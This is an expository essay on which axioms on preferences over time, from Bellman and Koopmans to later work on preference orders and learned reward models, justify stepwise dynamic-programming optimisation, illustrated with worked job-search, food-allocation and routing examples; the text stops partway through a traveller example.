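# Which axioms on preferences over time justify recursive optimisation in learned agents

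## Preferences over time, the Bellman equation and training on comparisons

Dynamic programming is a family of methods for finding a good long course of action by solving one step at a time. Richard Bellman developed it in the early 1950s. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act by trial and error, relies on the same idea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes both as ways of solving the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a situation in terms of the value of the next step and of what follows. Dynamic programming needs a full description of how the world responds to each action, whereas reinforcement learning can work from samples of what happened.

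Both methods need a goal, so somebody has to rank the possible outcomes first. Working step by step finds the top-ranked outcome only if the ranking has a certain structure over time. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans published the first axioms, or short conditions on a ranking, for such a structure. The question has become practical again because some systems learn their goals from human judgements, which nobody designs to fit an equation.

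A preference relation is a ranking that specifies, for any two options, which is at least as good. The options here are mostly trajectories, which are full sequences of states and actions. A state is the information on which the agent's choice, value estimate and reward depend at a given moment. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. A reward is a number attached to a single step, and the value of a state is the reward the agent can expect to collect from that state onward if it acts well.

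### A three-step problem, solved backwards

Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, introduce the method with a job seeker. In a small version of the problem, a worker has three years to work. Each year she is unemployed, she gets one offer, at a wage of 30 or 50 with equal probability. If she accepts, she keeps that wage to the end. If she refuses, she lives on 20 that year and waits for the next offer. She values next year's money at 0.9 of this year's, so her discount factor, the weight on the continuation relative to the present step, is 0.9.

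The calculation starts in year three, the final year, when any offer beats the 20 from refusing. The best results that year are 30 and 50, so a worker who enters it without a job gets 40 on average. In year two, refusing is worth 20 + 0.9 × 40 = 56 and accepting 30 is worth 30 + 0.9 × 30 = 57, so she accepts. The best results in year two are then 57 and 95, which average 76, so refusing in year one is worth 20 + 0.9 × 76 = 88.4.

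| Year | Offer | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 20 | accept |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 20 | accept |
| 2 | 30 | 57 | 56 | accept |
| 2 | 50 | 95 | 56 | accept |
| 1 | 30 | 81.3 | 88.4 | refuse |
| 1 | 50 | 135.5 | 88.4 | accept |

The worker can find the best rule with six comparisons. Listing every rule of the form "in this year, at this offer, do that" would give 64 rules to evaluate, and the gap grows quickly as the problem gets larger. Sargent and Stachurski mention a bookseller who stocks between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles, for whom the possible inventories outnumber the atoms in the known universe by about 20 orders of magnitude.

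In general form, the Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · E V(s′) ]

where V(s) is the value of state s, r(s, a) the reward for taking action a there, γ the discount factor, and E V(s′) the average value of the state that comes next. If the worker never retires, the year drops out of the state and one function V serves for every date. Accepting 30 for ever is then worth 300, and accepting 50 is worth 500. Refusing is worth an amount x that solves x = 20 + 0.9 × (½x + ½ × 500), about 445. She holds out for 50 however long it takes.

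In both versions, choosing the best step, given the best continuation, yields the plan the worker ranks highest. That property is recursive optimality.

### Bellman's principle

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) based dynamic programming on what he called the principle of optimality, which he repeated almost word for word in his 1957 book. Under this principle, whatever the starting point and first decision, the rest of an optimal plan must be optimal for the situation resulting from that decision. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) extends this to any intermediate time, so the decisions remaining in an optimal policy at that time must solve the problem that starts then.

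The usual justification for recursive optimisation is that if the tail of an optimal plan were not the best one available from its starting state, replacing it with a better tail would improve the whole plan, so the plan would not have been optimal. This argument assumes that the ranking of tails does not depend on what came before, and that a better tail makes a better whole. Both are properties of the preferences, and no algorithm can provide them. They hold automatically in Bellman's 1954 paper because the aim there is to maximise some function of the final state. The past can then matter only through the present state, and the tail has the same result as the whole plan.

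A small change to the job seeker breaks the principle. Suppose she hates to accept a wage she once turned down, and counts doing so as a one-off loss of 12. Her first offer is 30. According to the table, she should refuse it, then take 30 if it comes up again in year two. With the loss included, that plan is worth 83.0, while refusing 30 every time is worth 85.9. The table's arithmetic is correct, but her best response to an offer of 30 in year two now depends on what she refused in year one, which the table doesn't record.

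Bellman did not say which criteria his principle of optimality covers. Furukawa and Iwamoto (1976), in *Dynamic Programming on Recursive Reward Systems*, complained that the question had stayed open because he never gave the principle a precise mathematical justification, and they proved sufficient conditions for problems with finitely many steps. They require the total to be recursive, meaning that it can be computed from the first step and the value of the rest (economists call the function that combines them an aggregator). They also require it to be monotone, meaning that raising the value of the rest never lowers the total. These two conditions, plus a mild technical one that is unnecessary when best plans exist, make the stepwise equation correct. Bellman's own principle needs the stronger condition that raising the value of the rest always raises the total.

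A worker who judges a career by its worst year illustrates the difference. Suppose she has no offer in year one and lives on 20, then gets an offer of 50 in year two. Her worst year is 20 whether she accepts or not, so a plan that refuses the offer ties for best overall, even though it is worse from year two onwards. Solving backwards still finds a best plan for her, but it is no longer true that every best plan has a best tail.

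Kamihigashi (2007), in *On the Principle of Optimality for Nonstationary Deterministic Dynamic Programming*, showed that in problems without chance events, the Bellman equation holds for ordinary sums of rewards whenever its right-hand side never adds minus infinity to plus infinity. He needed no discounting and no bound on the rewards. He cites four works from 1982 to 1995 that raise doubts about the principle of optimality, but all of these doubts concern objectives that are not sums over time. Recent theory treats the principle as a property that a problem may or may not have. Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026), in *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, define it as holding when the optimal policies are exactly those that pick the best step given the true value function. They prove that it holds in many problems without discounting, where the standard proofs fail.

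### Delay, dates and changes of mind

Three conditions on preferences over time sound alike, and people often run them together. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates them with dated payments. Consider three questions to the same person:

| Question | When the person answers | Sooner payment | Later payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | today | $100 today | $110 in one week |
| B | today | $100 in four weeks | $110 in five weeks |
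| C | four weeks from now | $100 on the spot | $110 a week after that |

Stationarity means that delaying both options equally, with the decision date fixed, leaves their ranking unchanged, so A and B get the same answer. Time invariance means that moving the decision date and the options together leaves the ranking unchanged, so A and C get the same answer. Time consistency means that the ranking of two fixed future plans stays the same as the decision date approaches them. B and C concern the same two payments on the same calendar dates, so a time-consistent person answers them alike.

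Any two of the conditions imply the third. For these three questions, this follows because if A matches both B and C, then B matches C. Halevy proves it for all amounts and dates. For example, time invariance and stationarity together imply time consistency. Under time invariance, moving the decision date and two payments four weeks later preserves the ranking of the payments. Under stationarity, moving the payments back to their original dates while keeping the new decision date also preserves it. Only the decision date has then changed, so the ranking is time consistent. The other two cases can be proved the same way.

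So nobody can violate just one of the three. An impulsive person who takes $100 in A, $110 in B and $100 in C satisfies only time invariance. Someone with rent due today might take $100 in A but $110 in B and C, which satisfies only time consistency. A person who becomes more patient over the month, taking $100 in A and B but $110 in C, satisfies only stationarity.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz sees some intuitive appeal in time consistency as a requirement on preferences, but none in stationarity. In his example, a drinker's preferences are not stationary, yet the drinker and their future self agree about whether to have wine on day 10. Solving backwards requires time consistency because the job seeker's year-one calculation assumes that in year two she will still want what she now plans for that year. If she won't, she will drop the plan. Stationarity matters less in the three-year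 problem, where each year has its own values, but the version without retirement, which uses one V and one γ for all dates, requires it.

### What came before

None of this touches the refused wage, which is a matter of the past and not of delay. The relevant condition there is memorylessness: the ranking of continuations from a state does not depend on how the agent reached the state. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, state it for lotteries, which are probability distributions over trajectories or other outcomes. Let τ be a trajectory that ends in state s, and let L and M be lotteries over what happens from s onwards. Then

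τ followed by L is at least as good as τ followed by M if and only if L is at least as good as M.

A small map illustrates the condition. Two routes lead to the same place, and two exits lead out of it. If the condition fails, an agent may prefer one exit after the first route and the other after the second, so it has to check which route it took before it can choose.

Whether memorylessness holds depends on what the state includes. If the state contains only the year and the current offer, the job seeker who resents refused wages violates memorylessness, and her preferences are history-dependent. If the state also lists the wages she has refused, memorylessness holds again. This repair is called state augmentation. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) shows that some repair of this kind is always possible, by treating two histories as one state only if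 they end in the same place and lead to the same ranking of everything that could follow. However, this may turn a problem with finitely many states into one with uncountably many.

### Ranking gambles

Actions in most real problems have uncertain results, and a ranking of definite outcomes doesn't settle what to do about them. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z has not yet said whether y beats an even chance of x or z. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with this in the 1940s through four axioms on the ranking of lotteries:

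- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other. Indifference satisfies this, but having no view at all does not.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change which is preferred.
- Continuity: if L is at least as good as M and M at least as good as N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.

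Independence is the most disputed axiom. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains it with two coins that have the same probability of landing heads. The first gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the first coin, whatever the probability of heads.

A ranking of lotteries satisfies the four axioms exactly when we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, such that ranking the lotteries by expected utility gives the same order. To construct these utilities, we assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If a judge is indifferent between a middling outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, the middling outcome gets 0.7. The numbers are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

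None of these axioms concerns time. Applied to trajectories, they give each whole trajectory a utility, but they don't guarantee that this utility can be split into steps an agent can handle separately. Bowling and colleagues point out that one can always define the reward for a new step as the change in utility it brings, u(history plus step) − u(history). These rewards add up correctly, but computing one may require the agent's entire history, in which case the agent must still compare whole trajectories.

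### Goals learned from comparisons

Many current AI systems, including language models, get part of their goal from comparisons rather than from a hand-written reward. A judge, either a person or another model, compares two outputs or two clips (short pieces of a trajectory) and picks the better one. Developers collect many of these picks and use them to tune a reward model, a program that scores outputs or clips, so that the picked item tends to score higher. The tuning usually relies on a logistic formula. Developers then train a policy by reinforcement learning to earn high scores. A preference-trained system is any system whose training signal comes from such judgements.

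Here the preferences are the judge's, and a separate agent does the optimising. Pitis observed in 2019 that researchers commonly assume human preferences fit the standard value functions, and he knew of only one theoretical justification for this. He also noted that when a trajectory risked entering a dangerous region but happened to avoid it, it is unclear whether the judge should mark it on the outcome or on the quality of the decision. To mark the decision, the judge has to guess how the agent would have coped in that region.

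Given scores, the optimiser produces a policy even if the judge's ranking is neither time consistent nor memoryless, and the policy itself does not show that the ranking lacks these properties. So we need to know which conditions on the ranking make stepwise optimisation return what the judge ranks best.

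## Koopmans's postulates and the recursive utility function, 1960–1972

Economists had long described people as impatient, meaning that they like good things to come sooner. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) asked whether impatience has to be assumed or follows from simpler conditions on how someone ranks whole futures. He was not trying to justify dynamic programming. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, describe his axioms as a by-product that became the 1960 paper's most important contribution.

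The standard model dated from 1937, when Paul Samuelson gave each period a utility and added these up with weights that shrink by a constant factor per period. According to HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, an online history, Koopmans instead took his method from von Neumann and Morgenstern, starting from a ranking of whole objects and then looking for conditions under which numbers attached to the parts reproduce that ranking.

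Koopmans studies preferences over consumption programmes (x₁, x₂, x₃, ...), where xₜ is what a person consumes in period t. Programmes are infinite and involve no chance. A programme is in effect a trajectory reduced to what the agent gets at each step. Below, (z, X) is the programme that begins with z and continues with X, and U(X) is a number used only to rank X against other programmes.

### The five postulates

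| Postulate | Requirement | A ranking that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | A slight change to a programme changes U only slightly | Compare first periods, and use the rest only to break ties |
| Sensitivity | Some change in the first period alone changes U | Go by long-run average consumption |
| Limited independence | The ranking of first-period options does not depend on what follows, and the ranking of continuations does not depend on the first period | Prefer fish tonight if meat follows tomorrow, but meat tonight if fish follows |
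| Stationarity | (z, X) is at least as good as (z, Y) exactly when X is at least as good as Y | Prefer $100 now to $110 in a week, but $110 once both are four weeks further off |
| Best and worst programmes | Some programme is at least as good as all others, and some programme is no better than any other | Always prefer more money, with no upper limit |

The name "limited independence" comes from Becker and Boyd's (2002) survey in *Recursive Utility*; Koopmans wrote of the absence of complementarity between periods. Its requirement on continuations is close to memorylessness but doesn't involve lotteries. A person violates it if getting used to a large house in year one changes how they rank options for the later years.

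Sensitivity excludes a family of criteria, including long-run average consumption. Suppose a policy starves the first generation and makes every later one slightly better off. Long-run average consumption rises, and the first generation's loss does not affect it. HET Website therefore treats sensitivity as an ethical condition as well as a mathematical one. The postulate is weaker than that suggests, since a ranking that satisfies it can still accept this policy if the later gains are large enough.

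*Time discounting under uncertainty* (Bastianello and Faro, 2020) illustrates stationarity with a choice between two job offers. A new PhD is indifferent between a university that pays her 10, 20 and 1 in the first three months, and so on, and another that pays 5, 23 and 2, and so on. Then a law moves the start of the academic year from September to October and gives every new hire 7 in September as compensation. If her preferences are stationary, she is still indifferent. Stationarity is the most debated of the five postulates and the one experiments have mostly challenged.

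### From the postulates to an aggregator

The postulates imply that U has the form

U(x₁, x₂, x₃, ...) = W( u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, ...) )

where u gives the utility of a single period and W is the aggregator. The proof in Becker and Boyd is short. It takes for granted that a continuous U exists, as Koopmans did in 1960.

1. Pick any continuation R and keep it fixed. Define u(z) as U(z, R), the value of consuming z and then getting R.
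2. Suppose u(y) = u(z). Then (y, R) and (z, R) tie. By limited independence, (y, X) and (z, X) tie for every other continuation X too. So the first period affects the total only through the number u.
3. Suppose U(X) = U(Y). By stationarity, (z, X) and (z, Y) tie for every z. So the continuation affects the total only through the number U.
4. The total therefore depends on two numbers, and W is the function that takes them to it.

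W is increasing in both arguments. If u(y) is greater than u(z), then (y, R) is preferred to (z, R), so by limited independence (y, X) is preferred to (z, X) for every X. If U(X) is greater than U(Y), then by stationarity (z, X) is preferred to (z, Y).

Step 3 is where stationarity matters most. Limited independence already makes the ranking of continuations the same after every first period, but that ranking might need a new function, say U₂, and the one after it a U₃. Under stationarity the same U appears on both sides of the equation, so one function serves every date, as in the job seeker's problem without retirement. (The reverse does not always hold: some aggregators fit more than one U.)

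A ranking can satisfy the recursive equation and still violate Koopmans's postulates. The worker who judges a career by its worst year has a recursive ranking with W(u, U) = min(u, U), which Becker and Boyd list among their examples. But if a terrible year comes first, she is indifferent between all continuations that are no worse than that year, even if she would prefer one of them on its own. Her ranking is therefore not stationary in Koopmans's sense, and her W is not strictly increasing.

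### Planning without a sum

Nothing so far requires adding up rewards. If a person's consumption and next situation depend only on her present situation s and her action a, the best value available to her satisfies

V(s) = max over a of W( u(s, a), V(s′) )

where s′ is the situation that follows. This is a Bellman equation with W in place of "reward plus discounted value". The replacement argument behind Bellman's principle carries over, because W is strictly increasing and a better tail therefore always improves the whole plan.

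A small example shows such an aggregator at work. Let consumption in a period be 0, 0.5 or 1, let u equal consumption, and let

W(u, U) = u + b(u)U, with b(0) = 0.8, b(0.5) = 0.7 and b(1) = 0.5.

The more this person consumes now, the less weight she puts on the future. A programme of zeros for ever has value 0. A programme of ones for ever has the value v that solves v = 1 + 0.5v, which is 2. Suppose she has one unit of food to divide between two periods and no control over what she consumes afterwards. She values an even split by working backwards. If zeros follow, eating 0.5 in period two is worth 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.5, so the even split is worth 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.85. If ones follow, eating 0.5 in period two is worth 0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.9, so the even split is worth 0.5 + 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.83.

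| Consumption in periods one and two | Value if zeros follow | Value if ones follow |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 0 | **1** | 1.8 |
| 0.5, then 0.5 | 0.85 | **1.83** |
| 0, then 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

She eats everything at once if her future is bleak and spreads the food out if it is good. No fixed discount factor can produce both choices, because in a discounted sum the tail adds the same amount to every row, so the same row would have the highest total in both columns. Yet her preferences are recursive and stationary, and working backwards finds the best plan in each case, using only one number to describe everything after period two.

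In *Stationary Cardinal Utility*, Kochov (2015) traces a special case of this kind of aggregator to Hirofumi Uzawa and the general version to Larry Epstein, and notes its many applications in international economics, especially to small open economies. Models often let b fall as consumption rises, as it does here, because this helps guarantee that an economy settles at a single stable level. Kochov also points out that, without uncertainty, stationarity allows a much broader class of preferences.

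Beals and Koopmans (1967), in *Maximizing Stationary Utility in a Constant Technology*, optimise with a general aggregator W. They study a planner for an economy with one good, which people can consume or keep as capital to produce more. They define the discount factor at consumption level x as the amount that one extra unit of continuation value adds to the total when consumption stays at x for ever. In the food example this is b(x). Under further conditions on tastes and technology, they prove that every starting stock of capital has exactly one best plan, along which capital moves in only one direction or stays constant. Their proof uses the fact that the rest of a best plan is itself best for the capital reached so far. Capital can stay constant at a positive level only where the discount factor, multiplied by one plus the extra output from one more unit of capital, equals 1. Several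 levels can meet this condition, and the starting stock then determines where the economy ends up.

They also warn that, over an infinite horizon, checking a plan by altering a few periods and then returning to it can miss a bad plan. If a planner saves everything for ever, nobody consumes anything, which is the worst possible result. Yet no finite number of changes improves this plan, because once people have consumed anything, the stock can never catch up with its original path. Choosing the best step is enough only if the value of what follows is that of the best continuation, not that of the plan being checked.

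### Why impatience follows

Impatience, in Koopmans's sense, is a preference for having the better thing first. Suppose someone prefers cake for ever to bread for ever. She is impatient if she also prefers cake today and bread tomorrow to bread today and cake tomorrow, with everything after that the same. Zdun (2023), in *Remarks on a linearization of Koopmans recursion*, gives the general definition, in which cake and bread can each stand for a block of several periods.

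None of the five postulates is a condition on timing of this kind, but stationarity and continuity alone imply a form of impatience. The argument is easiest with Zdun's version of continuity, in which two programmes count as close if they agree for long enough at the start. C denotes the programme that gives cake for ever.

If C is better than bread for ever, then putting one day of bread in front of C gives a programme, (bread, C), that is worse than C. Suppose it were not worse. By stationarity, adding a second day of bread would do no harm either, nor would a third, and so on. Every programme in this sequence would be at least as good as C, and the sequence gets as close as we like to bread for ever. By continuity, bread for ever would then be at least as good as C, which contradicts the assumption.

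She prefers (cake, bread, C) to (bread, C). If adding one day of cake at the start did not improve (bread, C), adding more would not improve it either. But adding enough of them brings the programme as close as we like to C, which she prefers to (bread, C). Because C is cake every day, (bread, C) is the same programme as (bread, cake, C). She therefore prefers (cake, bread, C) to (bread, cake, C), which means she prefers to have the cake first.

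Here the continuation is cake for ever, and a similar argument works for bread for ever. For other continuations the general postulates give less, and the abstract of Koopmans accordingly promises impatience "at least for certain broad classes of programs". As Zdun notes, aggregators of the form u + b(u)U always give impatience. To see why, let P(y) be the value of y for ever, which is u(y)/(1 − b(y)), writing b(y) for the weight that goes with consuming y. Working out both orders and subtracting gives

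U(y, z, X) − U(z, y, X) = [1 − b(y)] × [1 − b(z)] × [P(y) − P(z)].

The continuation X no longer appears. In the food example, eating 1 and then 0 beats the reverse order by 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.2, and the table shows that gap in both columns.

In a follow-up paper of 1964, Koopmans, Peter Diamond and Richard Williamson studied a related property they called time perspective, which means that the difference in utility between two programmes shrinks when the same first period is put in front of both. In the food example, zeros for ever and ones for ever are worth 0 and 2. With a first period of 0.5 in front, they are worth 0.5 and 1.9, so the gap falls from 2 to 1.4. The intuition, according to the HET Website, is that two futures with a period in common differ less than two with none. Unlike the preference for cake first, however, the size of such a gap depends on the scale chosen for U.

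The result was awkward for economists who thought it wrong to favour earlier generations. A chapter in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* concludes that no utility function on all consumption paths can be neutral about timing and also satisfy the other reasonable postulates. The chapter points to Frank Ramsey's 1928 solution of ranking only some paths. A neutral utility function can exist on a restricted set of paths, provided the excluded paths are clearly inferior to those in the set.

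### The condition that yields a discounted sum

To get from W(u, U) to u + βU, with one fixed discount factor β (the γ of the earlier Bellman equation), Koopmans needed one more condition. He had it in the 1960 paper, and he returned to it in 1972, in a treatment that starts from the ranking itself instead of assuming a utility function. Bleichrodt and colleagues call it initial-tradeoff independence:

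(x₁, x₂, X) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂, X) if and only if (x₁, x₂, Y) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂, Y).

Limited independence covers a change in the first period alone, whereas this condition covers exchanges between the first two periods and requires that preferences over them not depend on what follows. The food example violates it, since the best way to divide the food depends on whether zeros or ones follow. The value of a programme in that example is u₁ + b(u₁)u₂ + b(u₁)b(u₂)U, where U is the value of the tail. Eating 1 and then 0 gives the tail a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and eating 0.5 twice gives it a weight of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Once the tail is worth more than about 1.67, the difference in weights outweighs the first plan's higher value over the first two periods. If b were constant, the two weights would be equal and the tail would cancel. Relabelling U cannot remove the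 reversal, because it leaves the ranking of programmes unchanged.

For a general W, the proof by Bleichrodt and colleagues relies on stationarity throughout. Trade-offs between periods one and two do not depend on the other periods. We can put a common period in front of any two programmes without changing their order, so the same holds for periods two and three, then for three and four, and so on. These pairs overlap, and a 1968 theorem by William Gorman extends the independence from overlapping groups of periods to all groups. The ranking then has an additive form:

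v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃) + ...

Now put the same z in front of every programme. Each x moves one place along, so v₂(x₁) + v₃(x₂) + ... must give the same order as v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + ... . Two sums of this kind can agree on every comparison only if one is a positive multiple of the other, apart from constants. Hence v₂ = βv₁, v₃ = βv₂ and so on. Writing u for v₁,

U(x₁, x₂, ...) = u(x₁) + βu(x₂) + β²u(x₃) + ... = u(x₁) + βU(x₂, x₃, ...).

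It remains to show that β is less than 1. The value v of having the same thing for ever must satisfy v = u + βv. If β were 1, u would have to be zero for everything. If β were greater than 1, v would equal u/(1 − β), which falls as u rises. Someone with these preferences could prefer cake to bread for any finite number of days, but bread to cake for ever. One further condition, such as that a programme which is better in every period is better overall, is enough to exclude this. The discount factor is then unique, and u is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

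The extra condition is much easier to doubt than the other independence requirements. If the first two periods are two generations, it is not obvious that a conflict between them should be resolved the same way whether their descendants will be rich or destitute. Becker and Boyd report John Hicks's similar objection that how much someone would give up now for more consumption in a later period should depend on what she expects to consume just before and after that period. They add that a fixed discount factor has strange effects in economic models. A consumer who faces a constant interest rate tries to save or borrow without limit unless the rate exactly matches her impatience. When households differ in patience, the most patient one ends up with all the capital, and the others spend their wages servicing debt. Stepwise optimisation does not depend on the discounted sum, and such results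 were a reason to keep the general W. They also count against treating the discounted sum as a requirement of rationality.

### A gap in the proof and its repair in 2008

Koopmans never stated exactly which programmes his ranking covers. He claimed his result only for rankings with a best and a worst programme, but speculated that this postulate could be dropped. Bleichrodt and colleagues show that dropping it does not work as he hoped, because if the ranking covers all programmes, the remaining conditions still force u to be bounded, which puts an upper limit on how good a single period can be. This excludes u(x) = x and u(x) = √x, two of the simplest functions for valuing money.

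The trouble comes from programmes that grow too fast. If u(x) = x, β = 0.9 and consumption grows by 12% a year, each year contributes 1.12 × 0.9 = 1.008 times as much as the year before, so the sum is infinite. Every programme with an infinite sum must rank above every programme with a finite sum. The finite group has no best member, because a little more in the first period always improves a programme. The infinite group has no worst member, because a little less in some period always makes a programme worse while its sum stays infinite. But Koopmans also assumed that the values of U fill an interval, which cannot be split into a lower part without a highest point and an upper part without a lowest one. One of the groups must therefore be empty. Constant programmes have finite sums, so the infinite group must be empty, which is possible only if u is bounded. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory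 of choice under uncertainty, which also ranked every conceivable option, implies bounded utility too, as Peter Fishburn discovered.

Restricting the ranking to programmes whose discounted sum is finite would be circular, since u and β are supposed to follow from the axioms. Bleichrodt and colleagues instead use two conditions that mention only preferences. First, every programme in the ranking must be exactly as good as some constant programme. Second, a condition they call tail robustness limits the influence of the remote future. If a programme is better than having c for ever, it must still be better when everything after period T is replaced with c, for every T from some point on. The same must hold with "worse" in place of "better".

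Their theorem covers any set of programmes that includes every programme that eventually becomes constant. On such a set, a complete and transitive ranking is a ranking by finite discounted sums, with a continuous, non-constant u, exactly when it satisfies these two conditions together with sensitivity, stationarity, initial-tradeoff independence and a mild form of continuity. The utility function no longer has to be bounded above. How much growth the ranking allows depends on u. If u(x) = x^s and consumption grows by a factor g each period, βg^s must be below 1. With β = 0.9 and 12% growth, u(x) = x fails, as above, but u(x) = √x gives about 0.95 and passes. Bastianello and Faro use this theorem to recover a version closer to the original, in which the ranking covers only bounded programmes.

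The repair leaves Koopmans's main ideas intact but affects what the discounted sum can be applied to. It matters most when consumption or reward can grow without limit.

### Why a later self may drop the plan

All of these results concern one ranking, which one person holds at one date. In the equation for U, the term U(x₂, x₃, ...) is the person's present valuation of a programme that would start now. Stationarity lets the same valuation be used for that programme starting a year later. The person's preferences next year do not enter the equation. Koopmans, Diamond and Williamson pointed this out in 1964. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, quote their remark that the postulates concern "only one ordering, namely that guiding decisions to be taken in the present".

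Suppose a woman ranks plans with an annual discount factor of 0.9 this year and will rank them with a factor of 0.5 from next year on. Her ranking is a discounted sum at both dates, so it satisfies stationarity at both. She can have 10 next year or 15 the year after. Today these are worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and 0.81 × 15 = 12.15, so she plans to wait. Next year the 15 will be worth only 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so she will take the 10. Working backwards with today's W correctly finds the plan she ranks highest today, but she will not carry it out unless she can bind herself to it.

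The missing condition is time invariance, which means that the same ranking applies at every date. Together with stationarity, it implies time consistency. Halevy proved this for single dated payments, and Millner and Heal extended it to whole programmes. Becker and Boyd write that preferences are time consistent when they are stationary and satisfy limited independence, but this holds only if the preferences are also time invariant.

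In Millner and Heal's version of time invariance, an agent's ranking next year must equal its ranking this year, whatever it has consumed in between. The assumption therefore excludes tastes that change because of experience as well as tastes that change with the calendar.

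## Dynamic programming from rankings alone, 1974–1984

Koopmans derived numbers from a ranking. In the 1970s, some operations researchers asked whether stepwise optimisation needs the numbers. Mitten (1974), in *Preference Order Dynamic Programming*, replaced the numerical objective with preference relations and gave conditions under which stepwise optimisation still finds an optimal sequence of decisions.

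Mitten intended his method for designing facilities and public projects lasting several periods, where no simple cost or benefit figure covers everything people care about. A computer presents a set of alternatives, the decision maker picks the best ones, and the process repeats stage by stage.

Suppose a town builds a reservoir in ten stages, with three designs to choose from at each stage, and its later options depend only on the latest design. There are 59,049 complete plans. Working backwards from the last stage requires only 28 comparisons of three options each, one for each of the three possible previous designs at each of stages two to ten, and one at the first stage.

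However, the decision maker must be able to rank partial plans from every situation, including those the town will never reach. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, find it more reasonable to assume a single ranking of lotteries over whole trajectories, and prove results about optimal policies from that assumption.

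### The monotonicity condition

The dialogue works only if an answer about the later stages remains valid whatever the town does first. Let action a lead from state s to state s′, and let X and Y be two continuations from s′. Monotonicity requires that

if X is at least as good as Y, then a followed by X is at least as good as a followed by Y.

In *Elements of sequential decision processes*, Denardo (1966) had already required this of numerical returns and proved that a single policy is then optimal from every state.

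For finite problems, the proof works without assigning numbers to plans. Let X be the best continuation from s′. Any plan that begins with a has the form "a, then Y", and by monotonicity "a, then X" is at least as good. The planner therefore has to consider only one plan for each first action. By transitivity, the best of these is at least as good as every plan from s. The same argument applies one stage earlier, and so on back to the start.

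This requirement is weaker than Koopmans's stationarity, which applies in both directions and uses one ranking for every date. Here each state can have its own ranking, a strict preference between two continuations may become a tie when the same step is added before both, and continuity is not assumed.

Dynamic programming can work even without completeness. If the decision maker cannot rank some pairs of continuations, the planner keeps every continuation that no other one beats, instead of a single best one. *Multicriteria Finite Dynamic Programming*, a thesis on problems with several objectives, allows for preferences that consist only of a set of paired comparisons. The method saves less work, though, when many continuations are unbeaten.

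### Two rankings that pass

Ranking plans by their worst step satisfies monotonicity, but an optimal plan can still have a suboptimal tail. If the first step is worth 2, for example, a plan whose worst later step is worth 3 ranks equally with one whose worst later step is worth 5.

In *Lexicographic refinements in stationary possibilistic Markov Decision Processes*, Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues (2018) study this loss of information, which they call the "drowning effect". They work with problems where experts can only order outcomes by how good and how plausible they are. In their example, the owner of a start-up can save or advertise. The two policies tie when judged by the best plausible course of events over two steps, although only saving can leave the owner poor. They resolve such ties by comparing further. For plans without chance, they compare the worst steps, then the second-worst,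 and so on. In the example above, 2 ties with 2, and then 5 beats 3. Adding the same step to two plans of equal length therefore no longer turns a preference between them into a tie.

A lexicographic ranking compares plans on one quantity and uses a second only to break ties. Suppose an engineer ranks repair plans for a reactor by the workers' total radiation dose and, if the doses are equal, by cost. Putting the same first step before two plans adds the same dose and the same cost to each, so their order stays the same. The engineer can therefore find the best plan by working backwards, carrying a pair of numbers from stage to stage instead of one.

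No single real-valued scale can reproduce this ranking if the dose varies continuously. If one did, it would give a cheap plan a higher number than an expensive plan at each dose, leaving a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different doses could not overlap, because any plan with a lower dose ranks above any plan with a higher one. Every gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as doses. But there are more doses than fractions, because the doses, unlike the fractions, cannot be written in a list.

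Koopmans's continuity postulate excludes such rankings, but stepwise optimisation over finitely many stages does not need that postulate. In *Dynamic Programs on Partially Ordered Sets* (2023), Sargent and Stachurski develop a theory in which values need not be real numbers. In one class of problems they mention, the value of a state is a probability distribution.

### A ranking that fails

Now suppose someone wants the total over two steps to be as close as possible to 10.

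| First step | Total if 4 follows | Total if 6 follows | Better continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | **10** | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | **10** | 6 |

Which continuation is better depends on the first step, so no ranking of the continuations alone can satisfy monotonicity. Someone who ranks them by how close each is to 10 will always choose 6, and will end up with 12 after a first step of 6. Adding the running total to the state, which is called state augmentation, makes "6 so far" and "4 so far" different states with different rankings, so working backwards is correct again.

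The same mistake can be harder to see when chance is involved. Suppose a traveller wants the best possible chance of arriving within ten hours. For the last leg, a slow train always takes six hours, while a fast one takes three hours 90% of the time and twelve hours otherwise. If the last leg were the whole trip, the slow train would be better, since it always meets the limit. But after a first leg of five hours, the fast train is better, since it still arrives in time 90% of the time and the slow train never does.

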